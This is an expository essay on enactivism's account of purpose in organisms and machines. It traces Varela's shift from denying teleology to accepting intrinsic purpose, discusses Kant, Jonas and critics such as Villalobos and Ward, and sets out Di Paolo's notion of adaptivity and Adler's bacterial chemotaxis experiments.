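# Enactivism on the purposes of organisms and machines

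## Purposes of one's own and purposes an observer assigns

Enactivism, an approach begun by the Chilean biologist Francisco Varela (1946–2001), explains the mind through the self-maintaining activity of living bodies. On its theory of purpose, organisms have goals of their own because they must keep producing themselves or perish. A system that does not maintain itself in this way has only the goals that designers, users or observers assign to it. Varela came to this theory late, having argued in the 1970s that no living thing has a purpose outside somebody's description of it.

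People say that a thermostat "wants" the room to be at 20 degrees, and biologists say that a cell "needs" sugar. Both respond when conditions change. The thermostat switches the heating on when the room cools, and a bacterium that runs out of glucose can start making enzymes to digest another sugar. But whoever turns the dial chooses the thermostat's target, and the thermostat is undamaged if the boiler breaks and the room falls to 5 degrees. Nobody set the cell's need for sugar. The cell breaks sugar down for the energy and material to rebuild its own parts, and if it finds no food, it stops rebuilding them and disintegrates.

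A sceptic can accept all of this and still deny that the cell has a goal, since "needs sugar" may mean only that certain reactions stop when the sugar runs out. Over his lifetime, Varela gave two different answers to the question of what, beyond the chemistry, would make it true that the cell itself needs sugar. Both answers use the same few concepts.

### The terms

An intrinsic purpose is a goal that a system has because of what it is and does, regardless of who describes it. An assigned purpose is a goal that a system has only because a designer, user or observer gives it one. Philosophers also call these intrinsic and extrinsic teleology, where teleology means explanation by goals. A knife, the standard example of assigned purpose, is for cutting because its maker or user gave it that job. Organisms, by contrast, appear to direct their own activity toward growth, survival and reproduction.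 Nahas (2025), in *Organisms as Agents*, finds the distinction in both Aristotle and Kant.

A purpose is not intrinsic to a system just because it is located inside it. A thermostat's setting is inside its case, but the purpose is still the householder's. Nahas makes a similar complaint about the evolutionary biologist Ernst Mayr, who in 1974 explained the goal-directedness of organisms by a genetic program. Such a program is a cause inside the organism, but that alone does not make it the organism's own goal.

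Many biologists would rather do without intrinsic purposes. When they say that a hare turns white in winter in order to hide, they may mean that hares which turned white left more descendants in snowy places. Teleonomy is this kind of talk about purpose, which biologists mean only "as if" and can replace with a causal account. The biologist Colin Pittendrigh introduced the word in 1958, and Mayr later tied it to processes that run on a program. This report follows Weber and Varela (2002), who use it in *Life after Kant* for "as-if" talk of purpose in general.

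The enactivists start from a definition of life that Varela worked out with his colleague Humberto Maturana. Maturana and Varela (1980), in *Autopoiesis and Cognition*, call a system autopoietic, or self-producing, if it is a network of processes that produce components, and if those components meet two conditions:

1. through their interactions they continuously regenerate the network that produces them;
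2. they make the system a distinct unit in the space in which they exist.

A cell meets both conditions. Its metabolism, the web of chemical reactions inside it, makes the molecules of the surrounding membrane and the enzymes that drive the reactions. The membrane keeps those molecules close enough together to go on reacting. Without it, they would drift apart and the cell would stop making membrane. A car fails the definition because its parts come from factories and its running produces none of them. A crystal also fails, because its parts are arranged in an order but don't produce one another. Maturana and Varela call a machine allopoietic, or "other-producing", if its operation produces something other than itself. A thermostat is allopoietic.

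Whitaker (2003) documents the origin of the word autopoiesis in *Encyclopaedia Autopoietica*. Around 1972, Maturana was talking with a friend who had written an essay on Don Quixote's choice between the path of arms (*praxis*, action) and the path of letters (*poiesis*, creation or production). Maturana formed the new word by adding *auto* ("self") to *poiesis*.

Autopoiesis in the strict sense is a system's production of its own components, and the standard example is a single cell. In *Principles of Biological Autonomy* (1979), Varela defined a wider class of systems, whose processes depend on one another to continue and together make up a recognizable unit. Enactivists now call this constitutive autonomy. In a mammal, for example, the heart sends blood to the muscles that work the lungs, and the lungs take in the oxygen the heart needs to keep beating. Whitaker notes that systems with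 this kind of autonomy, unlike autopoietic systems, need not produce their own components. Constitutive autonomy has little to do with the autonomy of a self-driving car, which means doing a job without supervision.

More recent enactivists add the condition of precariousness. A system is precarious if its processes would run down or fall apart without its own activity to sustain them. A cell, for example, begins to decay when its metabolism stops for good, unlike a stopped clock, which is still a clock. In *The Enactive Approach* on The Brains Blog, the philosopher Evan Thompson reports that he and Ezequiel Di Paolo now define an autonomous system as one that is both precarious and operationally closed, meaning that the results of its processes are those same processes. Maturana and Varela's early theory came close to this, observing that the relations that define the system vanish when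 the processes of production stop. But they left energy and thermodynamics out of the definition because they considered these matters of how a particular system realizes it.

How precarious a system is depends partly on how one defines it. Beer and Di Paolo (2023), in *The theoretical foundations of enaction*, distinguish systemic, processual and thermodynamic fragility. The three differ in which features the theorist includes in the system's definition and which the system has to maintain itself and can therefore lose.

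The last concept is the norm, a standard by which something goes well or badly for a system. Starvation is bad for the cell by a standard that comes from the cell's own continued existence, whereas a cold room is not bad for the thermostat in any comparable way. The theory's largest step is from the chemical fact that a cell will fall apart without sugar to a different kind of claim, that falling apart is *bad for the cell*. Enactivists have to show that self-production and precariousness are enough to support this claim. Weber and Varela argued in 2002 that they are, and Di Paolo later argued that a cell also needs adaptivity, a capacity to detect that it is heading for the limits of survival and to turn back.

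### Living machines without purposes

The definition of autopoiesis does not include a goal, and Maturana and Varela, who introduced the concept, at first concluded that living systems are "purposeless systems". They also called living systems machines. As Thompson (2004) explains in *Life and mind*, they used the word for any system whose operation follows from how its parts relate to one another, not specifically for artifacts. A cell's next state follows from its present structure and whatever now disturbs it, and no later state helps to bring it about. An observer, however, can compare an earlier state with a later one and say that the cell took in sugar in order to grow. For Maturana and Varela, the "in order to" belongs to that comparison. Functions also depend on an observer, since to give a part a function is to relate it to some larger whole that the observer has picked out. They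 accepted such talk as a quick way to help a listener picture how a machine works, but denied that it explains anything. In his 1979 book, Varela was somewhat more lenient toward such shorthand. He allowed biologists to say that three bases of DNA "code for" an amino acid, provided that the phrase abbreviates a regular chain of chemical steps within the cell.

Denying purpose now looks like an odd starting point for a theory of purposes, but Maturana and Varela had reasons for it. Maturana's medical students in Santiago kept asking what had begun when life began and had stayed the same ever since. He could list features such as growth, reproduction and heredity, but he had no way of knowing when the list was complete. He wanted to define a living thing by reference to itself alone, and he thought that a purpose always refers to something beyond the system. He rejected purposes to preserve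 the organism's autonomy. Both men also wanted a mechanistic biology, with no forces that physics does not already contain, and purpose had long been associated with vital forces. And they objected to the teleonomy of their day, particularly that of the French biologist Jacques Monod, because it subordinated the individual organism to a plan that the species defines.

The early theory did not favor the natural over the artificial either. Maturana and Varela held that any autopoietic physical system is alive, whatever its components, and they dismissed as nonsense the worry that life would lose its wonder if people could design it. They also held, without contradiction, that organisms have an organization no ordinary machine has and that talk of purpose is dispensable. Nahas concludes that an account of what is special about living organization does not by itself show that organisms have purposes.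 That requires a further argument, which Varela eventually tried to provide.

### The people

The argument he added owes a great deal to Hans Jonas (1903–1993), a German-born philosopher who was working out an account of the organism by the early 1950s. Jonas described an organism as a thing that exists only because of what it does and must keep exchanging matter with its surroundings to stay the same individual. Maturana and Varela developed autopoiesis independently of Jonas, in Santiago. Their essay appeared in Spanish in 1972 and in English in 1980, a year after Varela's own book.

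Thompson met Varela in the summer of 1977, at a conference Thompson's father had helped to organize. Varela was almost 31 and Thompson, as he recalls in *Life and mind*, was not quite 15. In 1986 they began writing *The Embodied Mind*, which they published with the psychologist Eleanor Rosch in 1991. The name "enactive" comes from this collaboration, but the idea is older. *Living Ways of Sense Making* (Thompson, 2011) cites a talk Varela gave at Stanford in 1981 as an early statement of it.

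Varela died in 2001, and his paper with Andreas Weber came out the following year. Others went on to develop and defend its view of purpose. Di Paolo, who builds computer models as well as writing philosophy, introduced the concept of adaptivity in 2005, and Thompson developed and defended the view at length in his book *Mind in Life* (2007). The cognitive scientist Tom Froese applied the theory to artificial intelligence in a 2009 paper with Tom Ziemke. The philosopher Xabier Barandiaran has tried to extend the idea of autonomy from metabolism to habits of perceiving and moving, which would make having a goal less dependent on being alive. In 2025 Di Paolo and Thompson, who both hold that organisms have purposes, published an annotated edition of the 1979 book in which Varela had denied it.

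### Other theories called enactivism

Two other groups of philosophers and psychologists also use the name "enactivism". Kevin O'Regan and Alva Noë, in work dating from 2001, explain perception in terms of a practical grasp of how sensations change as one moves. Seeing that a tomato is round, for instance, involves knowing how its appearance would change if one leaned to the left. Daniel Hutto and Erik Myin defend a "radical" enactivism, which holds that the basic kinds of mind function without any inner representations of the world.

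Varela's approach overlaps with both. *The Embodied Mind* tied perception to action, and it too denied that autonomous systems work by representing an independent world. The approach differs in its central commitment, which Di Paolo and Thompson (2012) state as the view that cognition depends constitutively on the living body, understood as an autonomous system. A robot with a camera and wheels might in principle master the regularities that O'Regan and Noë describe, or get about without representations, even if its owner supplied the batteries and replaced the worn parts. Varela's successors have a distinctive view on a separate question, which is whether anything goes well or badly for the robot itself.

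Whether a thermostat, cell, tree, torpedo or language model has a goal of its own depends largely on the test used. If a system only has to correct departures from a target, both the thermostat and the cell pass. If it must produce itself, the thermostat fails. If the goal must also matter to the system, we need an account of what mattering consists in, and the enactivist account relies on the fact that the cell can perish. By the standard that Maturana and Varela applied in the 1970s, no system passes, including the cell.

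## The tree and the watch in Kant, and Varela's change of mind

When Varela came to accept that organisms have purposes of their own, he and Weber presented the idea as completing a theory about two centuries old. In *The Critique of Judgement* (1790), Immanuel Kant had asked what could lead anyone to regard a product of nature as a purpose when nobody designed it.

For Kant, a natural purpose has to be "both cause and effect of itself", and his example is a tree. Being useful to something else does not make a thing a natural purpose. Pine trees thrive on sandy soil, but that gives us no reason to think that the sea once left the sand behind for the sake of the pines. Kant also distinguishes natural purposes from the products of human work. A traveler who finds a regular hexagon drawn in the sand of an apparently uninhabited country will conclude that a person drew it, because wind, waves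 and animals would almost never produce that shape. Kant calls the hexagon a purpose, but a product of art and so not a natural purpose.

### Two conditions for a natural purpose

According to Kant, a tree produces itself in three ways:

1. It produces other trees of the same kind, so the species keeps itself going.
2. It produces itself as an individual when it grows. A heap of sand gets bigger when someone adds sand, but a tree first turns the raw material it takes in into its own kind of substance.
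3. Its parts keep one another alive. The tree grows the leaves and the leaves sustain the tree, which dies if it loses them again and again.

Kant thought the phrase "cause and effect of itself" was inexact and replaced it with two conditions. The parts of a natural purpose must be possible only through their relation to the whole. They must make up that whole by producing one another, so that each is both cause and effect of the others' form.

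Many things that people make have parts that depend on the whole in this way. In Kant's example, a house brings in rent, but the owner built it because he already had the rent in mind, so the idea of an effect was among the causes of the house. Similarly, a watchmaker has an idea of the whole watch before making it, and this idea determines the size and place of every wheel.

But the wheels of a watch only move one another. A wheel does not produce other wheels, a watch does not produce other watches, and a damaged watch does not replace its lost parts or repair itself. The watchmaker, who is outside the watch, produced its parts. Kant concludes that a machine has only the power to move, whereas an organism has a formative power, which it passes on to materials that lack it.

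Weber and Varela (2002) thought that Kant had anticipated the definition of autopoiesis almost word for word, but the two ideas differ in places. Kant counts reproduction among the ways in which a tree produces itself. Varela (1997), in *Patterns of Life*, leaves it out of the minimal definition of life because a thing must already be a unit before it can make another. A mule, for example, is alive even though it is usually sterile. The tree is also an awkward example for Weber and Varela because they deny that a many-celled organism is autopoietic in the way a cell is. They say that it inherits its autonomy through its nervous system, which a tree does not have. The wider concept of constitutive autonomy covers trees more easily, since roots and leaves depend on each other without any nerves.

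### Why Kant made purpose a rule for judging

Kant denied that anyone could know that a tree meeting both conditions has purposes regardless of who looks at it. In section 75 of the *Critique*, he is prepared to say only that human minds cannot make sense of certain things in nature without thinking of a cause that acts on intentions. He distinguishes this claim about our minds from a claim about the things themselves, that they could come only from such a cause. Anyone who made that second claim would have to prove it.

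Kant thought we could not do without the idea of purpose. A bird has hollow bones, wings placed for flight and a tail for steering. Physical laws allow this arrangement, but they would equally have allowed a thousand others, so as far as those laws go, it is an accident that the parts suit one another. Anatomists therefore assume that nothing in an animal is pointless. Kant thought they could no more give up this assumption than physicists could give up the assumption that nothing happens by chance.

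Kant also had reasons for not asserting purposes as facts. The only causes we know that work from an idea of the whole are people carrying out plans, and if someone outside the tree had planned it, it would be an artifact. Saying that matter itself is alive would avoid the outside planner, but Kant thought this contradicted the concept of matter. Adding a soul would not help either. If the soul needs an organized body to work with, it does not explain the organization, and if it builds the body, the tree is an artifact again. Kant concluded that the organization of living things resembles no kind of causality we know. Treating purpose as a real cause in nature would bring into science a causality that "we only borrow from ourselves".

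Kant therefore calls the concept of a natural purpose regulative, meaning that it guides research, and not constitutive, which would make it part of our knowledge of the object. We apply it through what he calls reflective judgment, which starts from a particular case and looks for a rule to fit it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kant's Aesthetics and Teleology* notes that he made the same faculty responsible for judgments of beauty.

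Kant's view differs from teleonomy, although biologists who use "as-if" talk often claim him as a predecessor. Kant thought that no human being could ever replace talk of purpose with a causal account, even for a blade of grass. Weber and Varela insist on this difference because it leaves room for a view between theirs and the reductionist one. On that view, biologists cannot give up talk of purpose, even though purpose is not a fact about organisms.

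### From suspicion to "full fledged teleology"

In the 1970s Varela was more dismissive of purpose than Kant had been, since he thought biologists could do without the concept. By the 1990s he still denied that organisms have purposes, but he was describing them in terms that are hard to understand without that concept.

*Patterns of Life* appeared in 1997, but it began as a keynote address to an artificial life conference in the early 1990s, and some of its ideas come from an article Varela published in 1991. Varela argues that a cell acquires a point of view by maintaining itself as a distinct unit. He distinguishes the cell's environment, which is its surroundings as a chemist would describe them, from its world, which is what those surroundings mean from the cell's point of view. For example, sugar is food only in the world of something that can live on it.

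Since the environment does not supply this meaning, the organism has to, and Varela speaks of a "permanent lack" in living things. When the membrane tears or a substance in the cell runs low, the cell acts on what is missing so that its identity can continue. But he immediately warns that "no teleology is implied" by his "so that". For him, repair simply follows from the logic of a self-producing system. Later in the paper he goes further, writing that an animal must value whatever it meets, as something to like, dislike or ignore.

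Five years later, Weber and Varela supported their case for intrinsic purpose with a passage about sugar from the 1991 article. Nearly the same passage appears in *Patterns of Life*, one page before Varela's denial of teleology. So he changed his conclusion without much changing his description of the bacterium.

The 2002 paper does not mention that Varela had ever thought otherwise. Our knowledge of the change comes from emails that Thompson later described. In June 1999 Thompson told Varela that his commitment to phenomenology, the philosophical study of lived experience, seemed inconsistent with his old position on purpose. Both had been reading Kant and Jonas. Thompson asked what Varela made of Jonas's argument that we cannot recognize a thing as alive without recognizing it as purposive, and that only a being with purposes of its own can do this. Varela answered that he was "still quite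 suspicious". He preferred to talk about sense-making, in which an organism treats what it meets as good or bad for its own continuation, and said that whether this "turns into teleology" was another matter.

Thompson was not satisfied, because sense-making already looks teleological. To treat something as good for one's continuation is to have continuation as some sort of goal. He pressed the point again, and in December Varela wrote that he had come to a "broader view". He now thought that one does "recover a full fledged teleology", but of a kind that is intrinsic to living and needs no source beyond it.

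Thompson suggests several reasons for the change. Varela had become absorbed in phenomenology and had studied the biological tradition that descends from Kant. The purposes he had rejected in the 1970s were also of a different kind, namely the functions that neo-Darwinian biologists assign to organisms. Finally, he was seriously ill and had been through a liver transplant and chemotherapy. Thompson wonders whether this made him understand what it is for a living thing to struggle to keep living. These reasons may explain why Varela changed his mind without showing that he was right to do so.

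Thompson also tries to reconcile the two positions. He points out that the definition of autopoiesis mentions no goals and that Varela never changed it. He argues that purpose arises only when an actual self-producing system deals with its surroundings, so it is a relation between the two and not part of the system's organization. This works well for the meaning that sugar has for a bacterium, but less well for the purpose that Weber and Varela put first, the organism's maintenance of its own identity, because they derive that purpose directly from self-production.

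The 2002 paper also does not address whether Varela still considered organisms to be machines, although the contrast between the two was central for Kant. Thompson thinks organisms may not be machines. He draws on the theoretical biologist Robert Rosen, who argued that an organism, unlike a machine, produces within itself everything that does the producing, and that no computer can fully simulate such a system. Other theorists dispute Rosen's argument. Even if it is sound, it does not show that organisms have goals, because a system can be impossible to simulate fully without having any.

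### The argument of 2002

The case that Weber and Varela make has four steps:

1. Parts can form a whole that in turn shapes the parts, without a designer, and theories of self-organization describe how.
2. We know what purpose is from being alive, and so can recognize it in other living things.
3. Whatever produces itself thereby affirms itself.
4. It therefore has two purposes, to maintain its identity and to give its surroundings meaning.

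The self-organization in step 1 is meant to supply what Kant lacked. Varela, Maturana and Ricardo Uribe built a simple computer model of it in 1974, which Varela describes in *Patterns of Life*. Particles of a raw material and a few catalysts move at random on a grid. The catalysts turn raw material into links, which join into chains and eventually decay. Sometimes a chain closes into a ring. Raw material passes through the ring easily, but links rarely do and catalysts never do. New links therefore build up inside, where they can fill the gap when a piece of the ring decays. The ring forms through local reactions, without any particle containing a plan of it, and keeps those reactions going by holding their ingredients together.

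For step 2, Weber and Varela turn to Jonas's account of metabolism. An organism keeps exchanging its matter, so it is free of any particular batch, but it always needs some matter, and the supply may fail. Jonas thought we know this condition from the inside, in our effort to act and our wish to go on living. This is what he meant by "life can only be known by life".

Kant had used the same fact, that we find purposes in ourselves, as a reason for caution. When we see purposes in trees, we may only be projecting our own onto them. Jonas replies, in effect, that we are part of nature too, so what we find in ourselves is evidence about nature. Weber and Varela believe that Kant was moving toward this view at the end of his life. In the unfinished notes known as the *Opus postumum*, he traced our knowledge of physical forces to what we do with our own bodies.

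In step 3 they state, without separate proof, that self-production is "already and inevitably a self-affirmation". In Jonas's phrase, life says yes to itself. An organism has to keep making itself, it can fail, and everything it does bears on whether it succeeds.

The first purpose in step 4, the maintenance of identity, means maintaining a particular way of being, not merely surviving. A rock lasts longer than any animal, and Jonas observed that if lasting were all that mattered, life should never have started. The second purpose follows from the first. Because the organism has something to maintain, it finds some of what it meets attractive and some of it repellent, and its surroundings take on a meaning that they do not have for a chemist. Weber and Varela conclude that purpose is an empirical feature of organisms, but that it is objective only insofar as the organism is a center that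 organizes matter and a world around itself.

### Does what produces itself affirm itself?

A cell's production of itself is a matter of cause and effect. In the ordinary sense of the word, one affirms something one values. If "affirms itself" is only a vivid way to say that the cell's processes lead to more of the same processes, step 3 is true but adds no purpose, and Varela could have accepted it in the years when he denied teleology. If it means that continuing to exist is the cell's aim, or is good for the cell, then step 3 requires something beyond the chemistry.

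Self-organization cannot be that addition. Kant thought we had to judge organisms as purposes because we could not see how mechanical causes alone would produce them. If a theory of self-organization now explains how they do, his reason for speaking of purposes disappears, and the natural conclusion is the one Maturana and Varela drew in the 1970s, that organisms have no purposes. A better mechanism in step 1 therefore leaves step 4 with less support from Kant.

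The computer model from 1974 raises a similar difficulty. Its ring produces its own parts and repairs its own boundary, so if self-production were enough for self-affirmation, the ring would affirm itself, which hardly anyone believes. Varela could answer with his claim in *Patterns of Life* that a simulation helps us understand life without re-creating it. But he would then have to say what the ring lacks. The likeliest answer is that nothing is at stake for it. The computer goes on moving the particles whether or not the ring holds together, whereas a cell that fails to feed itself loses the means to do anything. On this answer, the cell's purpose comes from its precariousness. But precariousness is also only a causal fact, so it leaves the same gap as self-production did.

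Self-production is also a crude standard, because a cell either produces itself or does not. A starving cell produces itself until it dies, so this standard alone does not easily explain the ordinary judgment that the cell is already doing badly. Di Paolo introduced adaptivity partly to fill this gap.

Kant scholars object instead that Weber and Varela turn a rule for judging organisms into a fact about them. Weber and Varela are aware of the difference, but argue that we can now go further than Kant because our experience as living bodies gives us an insight that he reserved for a higher kind of intellect, one that would grasp a whole at once instead of piecing it together from its parts. This seems to overestimate what experience can reveal. People know from being alive that they are hungry, but not how the liver and the blood sustain each other, which is the relation of parts to whole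 that Kant thought we could not have insight into.

Andrea Gambarotto and Matteo Mossio argued in 2022 that the enactivist view is closer to Hegel's than to Kant's. Hegel admired Kant's concept of inner purpose but rejected Kant's restriction of it to how we judge organisms. He held that an organism really is an end that maintains itself. He also wrote that only a living thing feels a lack, which Varela's "permanent lack" recalls. Being Hegelian is not a flaw in a theory, but it means that Weber and Varela cannot use Kant's argument as a premise. They have to defend the claim that organisms really are ends, which Kant refused to make.

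### The circle and the candle

In *Living Systems*, the philosophers Villalobos and Ward (2015) argue that nothing in the biology supports that claim. They compare enactivism with the theory of Maturana, who continued to treat living things as natural phenomena without goals. Both theories start from the same facts about organisms, but only enactivists conclude that organisms have purposes.

Enactivists often say that an organism determines itself, while designers and users determine a machine from outside. Maturana thought that either every physical system determines itself or none does. Pressing the button on a washing machine starts the wash, but the machine's structure determines what happens next. In that sense the washing machine determines itself just as a cell does.

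Enactivists also appeal to the closed loop between sensing and moving. What an animal senses depends on how it moves, and how it moves depends on what it senses, so the process has no natural starting point. Villalobos and Ward agree, and compare the loop to a circle, which, unlike an arrow, has no beginning or end and doesn't point anywhere. If an animal is directed toward its surroundings, something other than the loop must make it so.

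This is a good argument against Thompson's *Mind in Life*, which derives purpose from the loop of sensing and moving. It is less effective against the 2002 paper, which relies mainly on metabolism. A cell makes its enzymes and membrane but not the sugar it absorbs. Its chemistry therefore distinguishes it from its surroundings without an observer's help, though having this boundary is not the same as having an aim.

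Their other example is a candle flame. Enactivists point out that which features of its surroundings an organism interacts with depends on its own makeup. Villalobos and Ward reply that this is also true of a flame. It needs oxygen but not argon to keep burning, and nobody infers that it values oxygen. Water in a mug takes up material from the tea leaves but not from the bag, and it has no preference either. Enactivists can say that a flame lacks the right kind of closed organization, and some theorists have tried to specify what is missing. Villalobos and Ward are not sure that the flame does lack it, but they mainly ask why closure should matter. If neither closed organization nor selective interaction is enough for purpose on its own, enactivists have to explain why the combination is. Villalobos and Ward allow that the enactivist view may be justified on other grounds.

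### Knowing life by being alive

Villalobos and Ward (2016), in *Lived Experience and Cognitive Science*, reject Jonas's appeal to experience as anthropomorphic. Jonas infers from human experience that every organism is concerned for its own preservation and desires what promotes it. Villalobos and Ward argue that science has a rule against unexplained purposes in nature, and that Jonas knew he was breaking it. Enactivists who want to found a new science of the mind must therefore either give up the inference or describe a kind of science that permits it.

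The journal printed several replies. *Phenomenological Teleology and Human Interactivity* objects that enactivists do try to justify their claims about purpose scientifically, and that if anything they pay too little attention to human experience. *Sweeping Anthropomorphism Under the MAT* finds the word "anthropomorphism" ambiguous in a way that leaves Villalobos and Ward open to the same charge. *Modern Anthropomorphism and Phenomenological Method* accepts the label and suggests that a modern form of anthropomorphism is compatible with the current life sciences and their variety of approaches. The first reply is the most direct, but its appeal to scientific justification leads back to the biological argument, which was missing a step.

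Thompson had earlier defended Jonas differently. He argued that we need the concept of a self-organizing whole to recognize a cell as an organism, and that this concept gets its meaning from our experience of our own bodies. In his view, a pure intellect that knew the position of every particle would not see an organism there.

He may be right about where the concept comes from, but it does not follow that everything in the original experience carries over when we apply the concept to other things. Weber and Varela, following Jonas, say that we know causality from the effort of pushing against things that resist. Yet physicists apply the idea of force to colliding stones without supposing that the stones make an effort. Enactivists therefore need a reason why purpose should carry over to a bacterium when effort does not carry over to a stone. Their reason is that a bacterium, like a human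 being and unlike a stone, must keep producing itself or perish. This is an argument from analogy, which weakens as the organism becomes less like us, so it is more convincing for a dog than for a bacterium.

One of the differences is consciousness. Weber and Varela call life "always subjective in the strong sense of the word". Thompson, who shares much of their view, doubts that single cells are conscious. He sees no reason to think that a cell has the access to its own sense-making it would need to form intentions, and he suspects that feeling oneself to be a subject requires a nervous system. But the purposes we know from our own experience are mostly conscious ones, such as wanting to eat or to go on living. If a bacterium's purposes involve no feeling, our experience is much weaker evidence for them.

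Di Paolo responds to the charge of projection by arguing that science and experience should correct each other. Experience suggests what to look for in an organism, and biology may then show that the first description was wrong or incomplete. When he revised the 2002 argument, for example, he kept the idea that things matter to a cell but denied that self-production alone explains why. This approach is reasonable, provided that biology could in principle also overturn the idea that things matter to a cell. Enactivists have not said what finding would do that.

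Froese and Ziemke (2009) concede that self-production does not logically entail purpose. Some enactivists still defend a very close connection. Huffermann (2025), in *Living Is a Teleologically-Constituted Mode of Being*, argues that purpose belongs to what living is, and that every living system is cognitive in a basic sense. But if Froese and Ziemke are right, Weber and Varela have offered an interpretation of organisms, which has to be judged against Maturana's by how well each makes sense of what organisms do.

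Even a conclusive argument that whatever produces itself has purposes would leave open whether machines can have them too. To conclude that a thermostat has no purposes of its own, enactivists must also show that a system cannot acquire purposes in any other way. Jonas's appeal to experience helps little here, because we learn from experience only what having purposes is like for a living thing.

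## The bacterium that swims toward sugar

In a passage that Varela reused in his paper with Weber, a bacterium swims to where sucrose, ordinary table sugar, is more concentrated and uses it to keep itself going. Sucrose would not be food for a cell that lacked the enzymes to break it down.

Thompson puts the point more strongly. Bacteria swim up a sucrose gradient, he writes, because sucrose is food for them and "more of it is better than less". Few people would dispute that a cell's metabolism determines whether sucrose is food for it. But Thompson also claims that the cell swims toward sucrose because it is food, and that the cell is better off with more of it. Di Paolo argued in 2005 that autopoiesis alone cannot make more sugar better than less, and Thompson agrees. Experiments in the 1960s give a separate reason to doubt that bacteria swim toward things because they are food.

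### Fine until the ground

Self-production is all or nothing, so by that standard a cell with enough sugar for an hour is doing as well as one with enough for a week. Having enough sugar to live on counts as better than having too little, but having more than enough counts as no improvement. The standard gives equally odd results for larger organisms. A climber who falls off a cliff goes on breathing and digesting on the way down, so by this standard he is doing as well during the fall as he was before it.

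Di Paolo accepted that autopoiesis (self-production) lets enactivists talk about purposes that belong to the organism, but he denied that it explains sense-making. To treat things as good or bad for its own continuation, a cell has to respond to them while it can still survive. Self-production alone makes a system at most robust, meaning it can absorb some disturbance and go on existing. A robust cell might live off its reserves during a sugar shortage, but it would do nothing differently if the shortage were about to kill it.

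Chemists have made something close to such a system. Thompson describes vesicles, tiny bubbles that produce their own membrane and can repair it when it tears, but have no metabolism and do not adjust to their surroundings as even the simplest microbes do. Thompson concludes that autopoiesis is necessary for life but not sufficient, whereas Maturana and Varela had held that any autopoietic physical system is alive. A defender of the older view could reply that a vesicle is not autopoietic, because it makes only its own membrane and lacks the network of processes in the definition. That may be right, but it does not answer Di Paolo's objection, which applies to any system that only produces itself, however complicated its network is.

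### Turning back from the edge

Di Paolo's solution was to add a further property, adaptivity. Every organism can exist only within certain limits of temperature, acidity, stored energy and so on. The states within those limits make up its viability set, *V*, and at the boundary of *V* the organism stops existing as that organism. Let *x* be its present state, *d* the distance from *x* to the boundary, and *v* the rate at which *d* is changing. If *v* is negative, the organism is heading for the boundary, and if *v* is positive, it is moving away. Di Paolo calls these directions of change tendencies. A system is adaptive if, at least in some circumstances, two things are true of it when *d* is small:

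1. It responds differently depending on whether *v* is negative or positive.
2. Its response to a negative *v* eventually makes *v* less negative or turns it positive, so that *x* does not cross the boundary.

The first condition is monitoring and the second is regulation. A cell monitors its condition if some process in it runs differently when that condition is getting worse. This does not require thought, or a part of the cell that measures *d*. The words "in some circumstances" are there because no organism can escape every danger. A bacterium that dies when someone drops it into strong acid may still have been adaptive.

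An invented example shows the difference between robustness and adaptivity. Two cells each start with 60 units of energy, and each dies if its reserve falls to 20. *V* is therefore the range of reserves above 20, and *d* is the reserve minus 20. Both cells spend 4 units a minute and take in 2 from the dilute sugar around them, so *v* is −2. After ten minutes, both have 40 units left.

The robust cell carries on as before and dies at minute 20. The adaptive cell starts to swim when its reserve is down to 40 and still falling. Swimming uses an extra unit a minute, so *v* is −3. Four minutes later the cell reaches richer water, stops swimming and takes in 6 units a minute, so *v* becomes +2.

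| Minute (invented figures) | Reserve of the robust cell | Reserve of the adaptive cell |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 60 |
| 10 | 40 | 40 |
| 14 | 32 | 28 |
| 20 | 20 (dies) | 40 |

The adaptive cell is adaptive because its falling reserve caused it to change its activity in a way that can reverse the decline. The size of the reserve doesn't make a cell adaptive, since the robust cell has more energy at minute 14. Survival doesn't either. If a current had brought fresh sugar to the robust cell at minute 15, when it still had 30 units, it would have recovered without doing anything, while the adaptive cell could have swum the wrong way and died.

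A thermostat is not adaptive in this sense, since the temperatures it keeps the room within are not the limits of its own existence.

### Illness, stress and behavior

With adaptivity, a living thing can do better or worse while it is still alive. A starving cell is already in trouble at minute 12, because it is heading for the boundary and its own processes respond to that. The falling climber is in trouble too, and if he grabs at a branch he is regulating, even though it is probably too late to save him.

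Di Paolo can also explain health, which is hard to do if a system can only exist or not exist. Suppose that heat damages the adaptive cell so that it starts to swim only when its reserve falls to 25. It still produces itself, and as long as sugar is plentiful it looks the same as before. But it can no longer survive the shortage it survived earlier, because the journey to richer water uses 12 units and it has only 5 to spare. Illness can reasonably be understood as this kind of loss of some of the capacity to recover. Under stress, an organism would still regulate itself but use up much of that capacity to do so.

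Di Paolo also uses adaptivity to distinguish behavior from mere events. Every cell exchanges matter with its surroundings, and so does a puddle. Di Paolo counts an exchange as an event if the cell only undergoes it, as when sugar drifts in through the membrane or a current carries the cell downstream. The cell is behaving when it changes the exchange itself, for example by swimming away or making more of the proteins that let sugar in. On this view, an agent is a system that regulates its own interactions with its surroundings. He and two colleagues later spelled out this idea in three conditions.

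This is a clear improvement on the 2002 argument, though it does not close the gap in it. A sceptic can still describe the adaptive cell entirely in terms of *d* and *v*, without the word "better". But the sceptic can no longer say that only an observer sorts the cell's states into those that lead to recovery and those that lead to death, since the cell's own chemistry now responds differently to them. Whether this sorting amounts to valuing is still open. It also matters what real cells sort by, and on that point the bacterium is a less convenient example than it seems.

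### What *E. coli* swims toward

The gut bacterium *Escherichia coli* swims by rotating long filaments called flagella. When the motors that drive them turn counterclockwise, the cell runs in a fairly straight line. When the motors turn clockwise, it tumbles and ends up facing in a random direction. The cell tumbles less often if an attractive chemical is becoming more concentrated, so it travels farther toward the chemical than away from it. Biologists use the term chemotaxis for this movement in response to chemicals.

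A bacterium swimming toward sugar looks like a textbook case of adaptivity, because the cell responds to whether things are improving. But it responds to a concentration outside the cell, which need not rise and fall with the cell's own reserves. Before the 1960s, many biologists assumed that the two were linked, and that a chemical attracted bacteria through the benefit they got from it. The American biochemist Julius Adler tested this in experiments published in 1969, which his former student Hazelbauer (2012) describes in *Bacterial Chemotaxis*, a history of the field. Adler found that *E. coli* responded to chemical relatives of the sugar galactose that it cannot metabolize. Mutants that could not metabolize galactose, or could not even concentrate it inside the cell, also still responded to it.

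Egbert, Barandiaran and Di Paolo (2010), in *A Minimal Model of Metabolism-Based Chemotaxis*, list the rest of Adler's evidence. Some chemicals that the bacteria metabolized extensively did not attract them. Attractants still worked when another usable food was present. Some mutants lost their attraction to a chemical but could still metabolize it. Attractants interfered with one another only if they had similar structures, as one would expect if they competed for the same receptor. Adler concluded that metabolizing a chemical is neither necessary nor sufficient for being attracted to it.

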